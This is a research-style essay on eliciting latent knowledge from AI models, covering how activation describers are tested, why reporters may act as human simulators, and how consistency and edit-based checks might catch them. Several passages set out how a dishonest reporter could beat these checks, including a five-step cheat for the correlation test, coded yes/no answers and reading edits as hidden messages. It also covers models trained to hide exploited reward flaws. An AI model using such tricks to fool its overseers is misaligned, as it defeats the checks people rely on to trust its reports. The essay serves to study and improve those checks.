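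*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tests whether describers add anything to what a model can infer from the input text alone. The tests used six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses, and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. A LatentQA describer with access to the activations averaged 64% correct, as did the ordinary model when it saw only the text. The ordinary model also averaged 64% when it saw only an imperfect reconstruction of the text, which the researchers had trained another model to produce from the activations. A good score on these questions therefore doesn't show whether a describer reads anything from the activations beyond the text.

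For a harder test, they fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people that the describer had never seen. Each biography gave six attributes, such as the person's country and favourite food. In one version the attributes fitted common associations with the person's name, in another the researchers shuffled them, and in a third they made up the attributes as well. Averaging the six published scores gives:

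| What the target model had learned | Describer | Model with only the text |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the name | 33% | 15% |
| Shuffled attributes | 3.5% | 1% |
| Made-up attributes | 0% | 0% |

The describer's score fell sharply once the names no longer helped it guess. If it had been reading the target model's knowledge, it should have done about equally well on all three.

Li and colleagues also reversed the test by training the describer, but not the target model, on made-up biographies. The describer still gave the answers in the biographies 27% of the time on average, compared with 24% when both models had been trained on them. Some of these matches are due to chance, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the describer did no worse when the target's activations could not have contained the answers.

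Karvonen and colleagues got better results on their own version of the shuffled biographies. Describers of open models were about 14% accurate, compared with 5% for the same models without describer training, and a describer of Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35% accurate. These describers had trained only on activations from the original models, so they could not have learned the biographies from their own training. The upper limit for this test is unclear because the fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

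More recently, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, deliberately trained one model to reconstruct the source text from a single activation and had a second model answer questions using only the reconstruction. On Llama's activations, this method scored 0.61 out of 1, compared with 0.42 for an Activation Oracle and 0.48 for LatentQA. When an answer is wrong, people can also read the reconstruction to see whether the error was already there.

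This method did best because the questions were about what the text said. For ELK, however, it is a human simulator by design, because the answering model receives only a version of the text. A tester could use it as a baseline for how well text inversion alone performs.

### A test procedure

A tester who wants to know which kind of describer training has produced could proceed as follows:

1. Ask questions whose answers a reader could not infer from the text. A human simulator gives the reader's best guess, so it should fail wherever that guess is wrong.
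2. Give an ordinary copy of the model the text without the activations, and ask it the same questions. If the describer is a human simulator, the two should have similar scores and make many of the same mistakes.
3. Keep the text the same and change what the target model knows, for example by fine-tuning a copy on an extra fact. A human simulator's answers should stay the same.
4. Run the describer with no activations, and then with activations from an unrelated text. A human simulator's answers should follow the new text. Answers that don't change at all probably come from the question or the describer's own knowledge.
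5. Repeat each question and rephrase it. Scattered answers suggest guessing. Steady answers that match the text-only copy, even where the truth is different, suggest a human simulator.
6. Move to neighbouring tokens and layers. A human simulator's answer should change at the token where a reader would first notice a clue. If it receives the activations of every token, it should also do well from early layers, which still contain most of the text, whereas the target model's own conclusions should appear only after it has worked them out.

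*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes a way to generate many questions for the first step. A language model splits the target model's written reasoning into two parts and writes a question about the second part. The question has to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on that text. Training on these questions improved the describer's overall score more than any other change the paper tested.

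In the second step, the tester should compare the describer and the text-only copy by AUROC, which Bauer and colleagues recommend over accuracy. A describer may have a badly placed cut-off, like the small model that answered "YES" to every logic question. On questions about whether the target model was telling a user what they wanted to hear, the original Activation Oracle was right only 50% of the time, but its output scores had an AUROC of 0.83.

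The describer's explanations also improved when it received more activations. When the target model was about to change its mind, they averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The describer needed about 20 activations to match a model with the full text. In an early run, Bauer and colleagues trained a copy with the same objective but gave it only the preceding text, and it did about as well as the describer. They aren't confident enough in that run to treat it as strong evidence, but it is the comparison that most needs repeating.

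### The same words with a different internal state

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, ran a version of the third step on Qwen3-32B. They wrote 25 problems in two forms, one complete and one with a necessary fact missing. They collected 54 fragments that appeared in the model's reasoning in both forms, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the describer the activations for just those words. In 53 of the 54 cases, the describer gave the same verdict for both forms on whether something was missing. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported that something was missing 59% of the time when the problem was complete.

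That is how a human simulator would behave, but it could also happen because the activations for those few words don't contain the information. Training a probe on the same activations to tell the two forms apart would help settle this.

A changed answer can also mislead, because activations at one token carry information about earlier tokens. In another experiment, the target model checked that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity and then wrote "Wait". The researchers edited the reasoning so that it checked the last digit instead. The describer received activations from the same tokens as before, and its answer changed correctly from algebra to digits, but the words "units digit" came just before those tokens. Across 15 edited cases, every correctly changed answer repeated a nearby keyword. A strict version of the third step therefore has to keep the whole text the same, not just the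 tokens whose activations the describer receives.

One result did favour the describer. Jakkli and colleagues pushed the target model's activations towards talking like a pirate. At a low strength, the target's text was nearly identical to its normal text. The describer detected the change, but a model that read only the text did not.

The fourth step exposed a different problem. Chinese models such as Qwen have learned facts about politically sensitive subjects that they refuse to discuss. The describer could state facts that Qwen withheld about the Tiananmen Square protests, but it is a copy of Qwen and had learned those facts too. It sometimes revealed more without any activations than with them. Training it to describe activations seems to have weakened the censorship, so its answers were not evidence that it had read the facts from the target model's activations.

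Even when nobody knows the true answer, a tester can change something that should shift it in a known direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this to check whether their describer could detect when Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. Its descriptions mentioned testing for 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work, while in 10 of 16 evaluations they did so for over 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten evaluations, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate fell or stayed level when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. It rose when they pushed the activations towards awareness of testing and fell when they pushed them away from it.

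A human simulator could pass much of this check because any reader can often recognize an evaluation, and making a prompt more realistic changes the text. The experiment with altered activations is better evidence because the prompts stayed the same, although Claude's responses may have changed.

### Agreement between a describer's answers

Repeating a question is a good way to detect when a describer is guessing. Bauer and colleagues tested their describer on models trained to give clues to a secret word without saying it. A single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and kept only the cases where at least eight answers agreed, 94.3% of those answers were right. This filter kept only 19.4% of the cases, discarding nearly all the wrong answers but also more than half of the correct ones.

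The filter works here because the text doesn't reveal the secret word, so a describer that misses it is unlikely to keep giving the same wrong answer. A human simulator looking at convincing footage probably would. Rewording the question is a useful extra check because it can show that an answer depends on the wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording changed the scores of their question-answering describers by about 10% in either direction.

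Their describer that works without questions tends to get themes right and details wrong. Its claims were more likely to be true if they also appeared in its descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The describer helped to explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English message in Russian. Its descriptions mentioned Russian at tokens before "vodka", the first obvious clue for a reader. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They later found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A describer that relied on what a reader would notice probably wouldn't have mentioned Russian so early.

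Disagreement between layers is harder to interpret. In a model with a hidden goal, descriptions of activations from just before the middle layer mentioned the goal, while descriptions from two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned only the habits the goal produced. Both sets of descriptions may be accurate for their own layers. A tester should therefore expect agreement between adjacent layers, but not throughout the model.

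### Planted secrets and hidden goals

Planted secrets give the clearest results because the researchers know the answer and the target model won't reveal it. Karvonen and colleagues' describer found the secret word in 21% of cases with Gemma 2, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On another task, in which Llama 3.3 followed coded instructions without revealing them, the describer identified 59% of the instructions and the earlier method 52%. Getting the target model to continue a sentence such as "The secret is..." worked better than the describer on one of the three kinds of secret they tested.

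When a describer gets an answer wrong, it has usually made something up. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their describer to express uncertainty, so most of the other 79% of its answers about the secret word were presumably wrong guesses. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the Activation Oracle answered 99.9% of questions, though its average score was 0.42. When Jakkli and colleagues asked their describer to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it kept suggesting 10 and 12, even when the right answer was 138 or −8,369. When they asked it about reasoning in mathematics, physics and logic, 49.4% of its answers were too vague to be useful.

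In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) had much more success with the secret-word game on Qwen3-8B. They collected activations while the target model gave a clue, refused to reveal the word, produced controlled text without clues, thought about the word, or answered an unrelated request. A describer trained on the ordinary model found the word 94% of the time on average. If all five situations counted equally, its success rate was at least 70% in each, including those where the text contained no clue. The word was harder to recover from models trained to refuse all requests for it.

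They then trained describers on activations from models that were hiding a word, expecting them to become specialists. But a describer trained on a model hiding the same word succeeded only 35% of the time, compared with 71% for one trained on a model hiding a different word. A probe could still find the word inside the describer, so the describer had received the information but learned not to report it. Neither the direct translator nor the human simulator explains this failure. Comparing describers with different training would reveal it, but asking the same describer again would not.

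One possible remedy is to train the describer on a version of the target model from before it acquired the secret. However, *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe...* points out that such a version may not exist, because some unwanted behaviour emerges gradually or during pretraining. In the paper's experiments, describers trained from two models that already had an odd habit rarely identified it.

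Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got better results with a describer that started as a copy of the suspect. The suspect was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on fake documents about flaws in the reward models used to train AI systems. Further training taught it to exploit those flaws, such as by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents investigated it with various tools. Using the describer, they could find the underlying cause of its behavior without access to the training data, and the descriptions sometimes included the name of the university in the fake documents.

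The describer had inherited knowledge of the same documents, so it might have recognised the chocolate habit and supplied the explanation itself. A good control would be to give it activations from an ordinary copy of Haiku on the same recipes, chocolate included. If it still mentioned flawed reward models, the explanation would be coming from the describer.

### Training for a better evaluator than any in the data

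Another approach is to tell a model how good its feedback is. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* attaches a description of the evaluator to each training example. After training, the developer describes a better evaluator than any in the data, hoping the model will behave as that evaluator would want.

In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 on political writing from four slanted points of view, labelling each example with its slant. They then asked the model for unbiased writing. It was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% after training with shuffled labels. Before any of this training, the model scored 82.0%, so the labels helped it keep some of an ability it already had.

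The other experiment rewarded Qwen2.5 for agreeing with users about simple sums. When a user's answer was wrong, saying so earned a reward of 1 and agreeing earned $s$, which represented how easily the evaluator was swayed. The training labels covered values of $s$ from 0.5 to 1.5, and the researchers then tested the model with a label of 0. It agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% without labels. Three of the nine training runs did not produce the effect.

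This is a smaller change from training than it seems. The right verdict already scored higher than agreeing whenever $s$ was below 1, so the model had been trained to answer honestly with some of the labels.

The Alignment Research Center had considered the general idea in 2022. A model would train on the judgements of increasingly careful evaluators $H(1), H(2), \dots, H(N)$, in the hope that it would learn the truth, which the sequence approaches. The Center objected that the model might instead learn to simulate $H(M)$, a better evaluator than any in the data but one that some tampering would still fool. If simulating $H(M)$ is simpler and faster than translating the predictor's state, training does not favour the translation.

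Evaluation-Conditioned Training labels each judgement with its evaluator. This prevents the model from using a single $H(M)$ for everything, because it must also reproduce the weaker evaluators' mistakes. But the simplest way to do that may be to model the process that produced the data. Given a label that this process could never have produced, the model may then infer the most likely explanation for the label, much as the predictor in the earlier example might treat an imaginary camera as a mistake in the data.

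The experiments don't address this objection, because people can recognise balanced writing and correct sums without help. A better test would include tampering that fools every evaluator in the training data, where only the experimenters know the truth. Making the label stricter until the answers stopped changing would not be enough, since the answers could settle on what the best imaginable human would believe.

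### Models whose own output someone has altered

It would be simpler if a model reported tampering without a describer. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested whether models comment on interference with their own writing. While a model answered a simple question, a program replaced every "the" it wrote with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from the altered text. The test ran 10,100 trials on each of 19 open models with up to 72 billion parameters.

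After a word was replaced, all 19 models gave lower probabilities to the tokens that followed, by an average factor of 1.06 to 1.7 per token, depending on the model. Individual models remarked that a word was out of place in 1% to 46% of their answers, but models said that someone had replaced a word in fewer than 0.1% of all answers. When they commented, they usually gave an innocent explanation, such as a typing error, a joke or a mistake in the user's question, and one model apologised for a slip it had not made.

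The models with the largest internal reactions were not the ones whose answers mentioned the odd word most often. The probabilities fell furthest for gpt-oss-20B, but only 13% of its answers mentioned the word. They fell much less for Qwen2.5-14B, where 46% of answers did.

A strange word makes the rest of a sentence harder to predict, whoever put it there, so the models' internal reaction shows only that the text had become odd. It doesn't show that they knew about the tampering and kept quiet. Nobody asked the models whether they noticed interference, and a "yes" would be weak evidence because models tend to answer "yes" to that question. A fair test would also ask models whose output nobody had altered, and count only the difference in how often the two groups say "yes".

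## What a pass is worth when a reporter can aim at the test

A consistency penalty pushes a human simulator to make its answers fit together. Christiano and colleagues describe this as a game in which the reporter tries to look consistent to people. They ask whether a dishonest reporter can win, and whether winning takes less computation than honest translation. If both are true, the penalty may only make the reporter better at deceiving people.

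### A false story that passes the correlation test

There is an argument that some false set of answers can pass the checks. If none could, the checks would be enough to determine the truth. But people often have to choose between several consistent accounts, and they do it by other means, such as preferring simple theories that have worked before.

Christiano and colleagues also sketch a cheat for the correlation test, which caught the human simulator because it almost never reported tampering and a successful defence together. The cheating reporter does the following:

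1. Work out what a person watching the footage would believe.
2. Find a feature X of the current plan, and two facts, for which these beliefs would produce a suspicious correlation across many plans.
3. Work out whether the correlation would be too negative or too positive.
4. Shift the probabilities of the two facts to cancel it, without contradicting the footage.
5. Repeat with other features and facts until the penalty is low enough.

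The earlier example shows how little this can take. When a plan includes the suspicious memory accesses, the diamond looks safe 49.51% of the time. Suppose the reporter wants tampering and a successful defence to look independent and equally likely. Each then needs a probability $m$ such that

$$1-(1-m)^2=0.4951,\qquad m\approx 0.289$$

The reporter can achieve this with a simple rule. Whenever the diamond looks safe, it reports both events 17% of the time, tampering alone 41.5% of the time and a successful defence alone 41.5% of the time. In 200 worlds, the expected counts are:

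| Reporter | Both | Tampering only | Diamond safe only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 1.0 | 97.0 | 1.0 | 101.0 |
| Human simulator | 0.5 | 49.3 | 49.3 | 101.0 |
| Adjusted simulator | 16.8 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 101.0 |

The adjusted answers have no correlation, so they pass, but they are further from the truth about the diamond than before. The adjusted simulator reports a safe diamond in about 58 worlds, compared with about 50 for the ordinary simulator and a true number of 2. If the test rewards positive correlations, the simulator can overcorrect and score better than the direct translator.

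### What the cheat costs

Working out which way to adjust takes the most computation. The reporter has to determine whether, across many plans with the same feature, the diamond looks safe more or less often than people expect. The obvious way to do this is to run the predictor on a sample of those plans. The direct translator doesn't need this extra computation, because the predictor has already analysed the one plan in question.

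Christiano and colleagues suggest that the cheat could use a model of intermediate size. Suppose the human Bayes net has $N$ nodes and the predictor's has $10^{12}N$. The reporter learns a model with $2N$ nodes, which captures somewhat more than people know. Where its answers differ from people's, they are probably right, so they can indicate the direction of the adjustment. Running this model 10,000 times means visiting 20,000$N$ nodes. If the direct translator has to visit even one in a million of the predictor's nodes, it visits $10^6N$, which is 50 times as many. A bigger predictor could increase the computation needed for translation, but would not affect the computation needed for the cheat.

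A commenter in the forum discussion of the proposal objected that a model twice the size of the human model should lack most of a vastly larger predictor's knowledge. It might include the fact that repeated memory accesses can corrupt a camera feed, but not some stranger hack. On plans that use the stranger hack, the reporter would lack the information to choose what to adjust, and the suspicious correlations would return. The direct translator would then get the better score, and the builder could make the penalty large enough for the difference to matter.

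The reply was that the cheat can score slightly worse on consistency and still be selected if it is faster and simpler. A rough estimate of how much the predictor and people disagree would remove most of the correlation. The largest correlations should also come from the largest disagreements, which the intermediate model is most likely to detect.

The numbers support part of this reply. Suppose the intermediate model estimates that the diamond looks safe in 30% of worlds with the memory accesses, well below the true figure. If the reporter adjusts its answers using that estimate, the correlation between its answers is −0.15, compared with −0.32 for the ordinary simulator. An honest reporter would show about −0.10 if the vault could either defend the diamond or tamper, but not both, so a tester might accept −0.15.

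But a rough estimate is possible only for hacks the intermediate model partly understands. For others, the correlation stays at −0.32. The reply gives no strong reason to think that a model only slightly better than people could detect the predictor's biggest advantages over them. Christiano and colleagues call their general argument "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check might give the direct translator a large computational advantage.

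The commenter also considered a reporter that uses the intermediate model when that model understands everything relevant, and otherwise translates the predictor's state. This would be a good outcome, because the intermediate model would give the reporter true answers to the easier questions with less computation.

Honest translation can be practical even if it takes a lot of compute. If training a reporter takes a tenth as much compute as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's share raises the total by only about 9%, which a builder could easily accept. The difficulty is getting training to produce the honest reporter when a dishonest one does equally well with less compute.

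Friedl and colleagues' result for perfect labels follows from a lemma about any two goals that reward the same behaviour throughout training. Being honest and looking consistent to people are two such goals if a reporter that aims only to look consistent gets a perfect score. A penalty on computation can make training favour one reporter over the other, but it may favour the dishonest one.

### Random comparisons and separated provers

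One reason for optimism is that a false story has to hold up in many situations. If a plan can have or lack each of 50 features, there are $2^{50}$ combinations, about 1.1 quadrillion. When the tester picks comparisons at random, the reporter can't predict which other situations its answer has to fit. The direct translator doesn't need to, because true answers already fit together. Christiano and colleagues can therefore imagine tests that are easiest to pass by answering honestly.

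The comparison with interactive proofs makes this more precise. A single prover questioned by a weak verifier can find the most convincing answers using polynomial space, meaning memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The verifier therefore can't use the prover to establish anything that would take more memory than that to check. Two provers questioned separately have to plan their answers together, and finding the best plan generally can't be done even in exponential time.

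A reporter answering about different worlds resembles a set of separated provers. Even if the provers agree on a strategy before the questions start, the theorem guarantees that no strategy for defending a false claim passes often enough to fool the verifier. Nobody has proved anything similar about people's checks on a reporter, and the argument that some cheat always exists suggests that no such guarantee holds.

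The copies of a reporter also share all their weights, so every copy can use any story learned in training. Each copy of the adjusted simulator, for example, only has to report both events 17% of the time when the memory accesses are present and the diamond looks safe. It can base the random choice on some irrelevant number in the predictor's state, without any information about which other worlds the tester has sampled.

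This works for a test of overall frequencies, but a test of particular pairs is harder to fake. When two plans have the same opening minutes, the answers about tampering and defence in those minutes must match. If both copies choose at random with the probabilities above, they match only 37% of the time. The copies could base their choices on something the two plans share, such as the first few actions, but the tester can vary which parts the plans share. A reporter could store one rule for the memory accesses but not a separate rule for each of a quadrillion combinations, so it would have to find a general method for inventing consistent answers.

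### Facts that the footage leaves open

Consistency checks rule out some false stories, but many may remain. Suppose the camera feed might be frozen, and the tester asks whether the diamond is in the vault at each of 20 successive minutes. Without constraints, there are $2^{20}$ possible sets of answers, about a million. If a stolen diamond never comes back, only 21 are left: the diamond is present throughout, gone from the start, or stolen before one of the other 19 minutes. All 21 fit the footage, and the checks can't identify the true one.

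Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest hoped to choose among the remaining stories by rewarding useful answers. In one proposal, the system could forecast the rest of a video only by questioning the reporter. A human simulator would pass on less of what the system knew, so the system's forecasts should be worse.

An answer can be useful without being true. If tampering has a 1% chance of happening, an honest answer about whether it happened carries 0.08 bits of information on average. A reporter that uses "yes" and "no" as a code can send a full bit per answer, about 12 times as much. Once the second AI has learned the code, the reward favours coded answers over honest ones.

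Consistency requirements make such a code less efficient. In the example with 20 questions, they reduce the longest possible message from 20 bits to about 4.4. The forecasting proposal also suggests penalising long, unpredictable or unnatural answers, but acknowledges that a penalty on unpredictability would not stop every code.

Rewarding answers for being useful to people fails for a simpler reason. The human simulator has access to the predicted footage, and it describes a world in which people would expect that footage. If it says the diamond is safe and the camera is working, people will correctly predict that the camera will show a diamond. The truth might help them less, because they may not understand how the tampering works.

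In another proposal, the predictor passes part of its work to an AI that reasons in human concepts, and the reporter describes the situation to that AI. The hope is that only an accurate description would get useful work out of it. The Center's counterexample is a reporter that describes an imaginary computer in the corner of the room, running some calculation that the predictor needs. If the computer's output seems to determine what happens next, the other AI will do the calculation, so a false description will have been very useful.

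Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a reward of this general kind when they trained a describer to help a second model rebuild activations. The reward doesn't require the description to be readable or even related to what the activation represents. The descriptions remained readable because the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the describer for drifting too far in later training.

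A description's usefulness and accuracy can improve at different rates. The second model explained 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations after the initial training and 60% to 80% by the end. The descriptions also became more informative, but the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly the same.

### The probability that a passing reporter is honest

How much a pass should raise confidence in a reporter depends on how often honest reporters and human simulators pass. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

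$$\frac{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{simulator}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{honest})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{simulator})}\times\frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{simulator})}$$

The following table uses invented pass rates and assumes that every reporter is either honest or a human simulator. The middle two columns of results start from even odds that the reporter is honest, and the last starts from a 10% chance.

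| Situation | Honest reporters that pass | Simulators that pass | Chance of honesty after a pass | Chance of honesty after a failure | After a pass, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulators have not trained on the test | 95% | 20% | 83% | 6% | 35% |
| Simulators have trained on the test | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| They have trained on it, and mistaken human beliefs make more honest reporters fail | 70% | 95% | 42% | 86% | 8% |

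When the simulators have trained on the test, a pass is no evidence of whether a reporter is honest. If the test also contains people's mistakes, a pass is evidence against honesty and a failure is evidence for it. A tester who wrongly assumed that the first row applied would report 83% confidence that a reporter was honest when only 42% was warranted.

These figures hold the starting odds fixed, but *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out that training on a test can change those odds too. Suppose a consistency penalty makes the test useless but raises the share of honest reporters from 50% to 90%. A reporter that passes is then 90% likely to be honest, which is better than the 83% from a test kept out of training. The essay suggests that a test may help most early in training, before a model can get around it. For a consistency penalty, the gain depends on whether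 honesty is the easiest way to pass, which Christiano and colleagues could not settle.

### Keeping some tests out of training

Without evidence that a penalty makes honesty more common, it is safer to keep some tests out of training. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which 10% of training methods produce an aligned AI, and a test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers train normally, discard every AI that fails and try another random method, the first one to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned, by Bayes' rule. If they train on the test and it is easy to get around, the chance is probably still about 10%, though that figure is a judgement about what training would do.

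Starting over with a reporter should take less work than starting over with a whole AI, because the predictor can stay the same. But, as a commenter on that essay noted, the attempts may be related. If they are, repeated failures are evidence against the method. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a method produces honest reporters half the time and a 50% chance that it never does. With the pass rates in the table's first row, a reporter that passes on the first attempt has a 61% chance of being honest. If the first four attempts fail and the fifth passes, the chance is only 15%, because the method has probably produced only simulators, one of which passed by chance. After a run of failures, a builder should consider abandoning the method instead of waiting for a pass.

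Developers usually use earlier scores to decide which method to try next, rather than drawing methods at random. This can slowly fit the method to the reserved test, although it tends to do less damage than training on the test directly. A second reserved test, kept for the final decision, would help.

The reserved tests should differ in kind from those used in training. A reporter that has learned to remove suspicious correlations for some features of a plan may do the same for new ones, so paired plans or revision tests would be a better reserve than new correlation tests. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster's answers to fit some logical rules, its consistency on other rules did not reliably improve, which suggests that different tests can remain informative.

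For the same reason, testers should not treat related tests as independent evidence. Suppose three tests each pass 95% of honest reporters and 20% of simulators. If the tests are independent, passing all three raises the chance that a reporter is honest from 50% to 99%. But the 20% of simulators that pass may be the ones that have learned to remove suspicious correlations. If so, they pass all three tests, and the chance stays close to the 83% that passing one test would give.

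Testers also need to estimate the pass rates. *Calibrating alignment evals* recommends planting known faults in models and counting how many an evaluation catches, because the same pass rate is much weaker evidence if the evaluation misses many faults. If a consistency test catches 60% of simulators and passes 95% of honest reporters, a pass raises the chance of honesty from 50% to 70%. If the test catches 99% of simulators instead, a pass raises that chance to 99%.

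To apply this to ELK, researchers could produce human simulators on purpose by staging tampering that fools the labellers and training reporters on the mistaken labels. They could train some of these simulators further with a consistency penalty, then compare how many in each group pass the reserved tests. The comparison would show how much of a test's value remains after a reporter learns to pass a different one. It might still overestimate how well the tests detect simulators that arise in other ways.

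### Reporters that raise an alarm

Christiano and colleagues recommend training many reporters and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. The reporters should differ in their data, penalties and architecture. Some should learn from especially careful labels, and some from data withheld from the predictor, to make it harder to work out what the human judges can detect.

The minority deserves attention because a reporter is more likely to miss tampering that no person would suspect than to invent it. A reporter that does well in training and then goes wrong is probably saying what a person would believe. If one reporter describes tampering that no person would have suspected, it has most likely found something in the predictor's state. This reasoning fails if training rewarded reporters for raising alarms or for differing from one another. The ACE method of Daniels and colleagues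 trains two classifiers to disagree, so it needs other evidence that their disagreement is about tampering.

An ensemble also lets the builder try several penalties without worrying that one accidentally favours the human simulator. If each of ten reporters independently had a 20% chance of being honest, there would be an 89% chance that at least one was. But if the human simulator is simpler under every penalty, all ten may be simulators. Combining reporters also adds false alarms. Ten reporters that each wrongly reject 5% of good plans could together reject about 40% if their mistakes are independent.

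Some contest entrants proposed the opposite rule, keeping the reporters that agree with the rest. The Center objected that this can help only if some reporters are already direct translators, and getting even one is most of the problem. If training favours particular human simulators, they will tend to benefit more from the rule than direct translators will.

Suppose nine of the ten reporters are identical human simulators and the tenth is a direct translator. The translator disagrees with the simulators only on the 10% of plans with hidden tampering, so it agrees with each of them 90% of the time. Each simulator agrees with the other eight every time and with the translator 90% of the time, which averages 98.9%. Selecting for agreement would therefore discard the only honest reporter, because it reports the tampering that the others miss.

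## Looking inside the model for why the answers agree

The tests so far judge a reporter by its answers, and a reporter can learn to make its answers agree. A tester with access to the model's internals can also investigate why they agree. The tester might change the predictor's internal state to see which answers change, or look for an explanation in the model's computation.

### Changing one fact and checking the rest

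Abram Demski won a prize in the ELK contest for a test that edits the predictor's state. The Alignment Research Center describes it roughly as follows:

1. Have the predictor draw a *z* for some plan, and question the reporter about it.
2. Pick one question and a different answer to it, such as "no" instead of "yes" to "Is the diamond present?"
3. Find the smallest change to *z* that makes the reporter give the new answer.
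4. Recompute everything in the predictor that depends on the changed values, including the forecast footage.
5. Show the reporter the new state, with no record of the edit, and ask it other questions.
6. Have a person judge whether the new answers and the new footage make sense together.

If $r(Q,z)$ is the reporter's answer to question $Q$, and $A$ is the answer the tester wants, the third step looks for

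$$z'=\arg\min_{\tilde z}\,d(z,\tilde z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad r(Q,\tilde z)=A$$

where $d$ is the size of the change, for example the number of values altered.

Suppose the diamond weighs 50 grams and its pedestal stands on a scale that the camera doesn't show. The predictor forecasts the scale's reading as well as the footage. Flipping the answer about the diamond might then give these results:

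| | Before the edit | Direct translator, after | Human simulator, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond present? | Yes | No | No |
| Where is it? | On the pedestal | Outside the vault | Outside the vault |
| What weight is on the pedestal? | 50 g | 0 g | 0 g |
| Forecast footage | Diamond | Empty pedestal | Empty pedestal |
| Forecast scale reading | 50 g | 0 g | 50 g |

The direct translator's answer comes from the part of the state that records where the diamond is, so the edit has to change that part. The camera and scale forecasts both depend on it, so both change. The human simulator's answer comes from the footage, so the smallest edit changes only the picture. The scale forecast doesn't depend on the picture, so it stays at 50 grams, which makes no sense if the diamond is gone.

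A stricter version requires the edit to leave the footage unchanged. For a direct translator, the edit might remove the diamond and freeze the camera feed, and the reporter would then describe both changes. A human simulator can't pass, because its answers depend only on the plan and the footage, and the edit changes neither. Even if it has a separate component that models the predictor well enough to make the right edit, it will still answer from the footage that the diamond is present when given the edited state afresh.

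The tester knows the diamond is gone, having asked for a world without it. The main attraction of the test is that the tester knows this however complicated the theft is, and the reporter isn't told that the tester knows. Ordinary labels cover only situations that people can work out.

The tester knows what the edit was supposed to do but can't be sure it did so, because the procedure uses the reporter's own answers to find the edit. If those answers don't track whether the diamond is there, the edit may not have removed the diamond.

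### Edits that miss their target

The Center gave two counterexamples. In the first, the reporter's answers don't depend on any fixed part of the predictor's state. The predictor might store a long list of claims in some internal language, and the position of each claim might depend on the order in which it recorded other facts. The diamond's location could be entry 412 for one plan and entry 9,070 for another, with many later entries derived from it. A correct edit would have to find the right entry and everything derived from it, and the Center found no definition of the smallest change that reliably does this.

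The second counterexample is a reporter that treats the edit as an instruction. It checks one small part of the predictor's state, which the Center calls the signal. As long as the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person watching the footage. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter interprets the alteration as a message, such as "pretend the diamond is gone", and simulates a person answering questions about that imaginary world.

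Such a code can be very short. Twenty binary values can encode about a million messages, while a proper edit to the diamond's location might alter thousands of values. The search for the smallest change will therefore find the message instead of the proper edit, and the resulting answers will be as consistent as a person could make them.

Altering only the signal leaves the forecast footage unchanged, so the tester can also check the footage against the reporter's answer. If the tester asks for a world in which the lights are off and the forecast still shows a bright room, the reporter has to make up an explanation. A few such explanations might be believable, but a long series would not be. The reporter could change its answer only when the footage has changed to match, but then the smallest edit that changes the answer would be larger.

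Demski suggested penalising a reporter that always reads messages from the same place, but a reporter could spread them across the state. The problem is worst when the test is part of training, because training then rewards the reporter for developing a code for these messages. There is no obvious reason why a reporter that has never trained on edited states would develop such a code, so the test looks more promising as an audit after training.

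### Experiments with edited activations

In 2025, Johnston and colleagues used estimated edits to detect when a quirky model was following Bob's faulty rule instead of answering correctly. Their detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to separate hard questions with new Alice-like names from those with new Bob-like names.

One detector looked at attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. For each head, the researchers estimated how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if they replaced the head's activation $a$ with its average value $\bar a$. They did this from gradients, without running every edit:

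$$\text{effect}\approx(\bar a-a)\cdot\frac{\partial\,(s_{\text{Yes}}-s_{\text{No}})}{\partial a}$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for each answer. Another detector used a probe trained to predict the model's answers, and estimated how much less accurate the probe would become after edits to earlier layers. The researchers compared both with a detector that used the activations directly. All three judged a case by how isolated it was from the trusted ones, and their average AUROCs were:

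| Model | Activations | Effect of edits on the answer | Effect of edits on the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.846 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.762 | 0.730 | 0.737 |

Detectors based on the estimated effects of edits had no clear advantage on average over detectors based on activations. They sometimes did modestly better than chance where the activation-based ones did no better than chance, so the two kinds of measurement gave somewhat different information. Simply combining them didn't improve the results.

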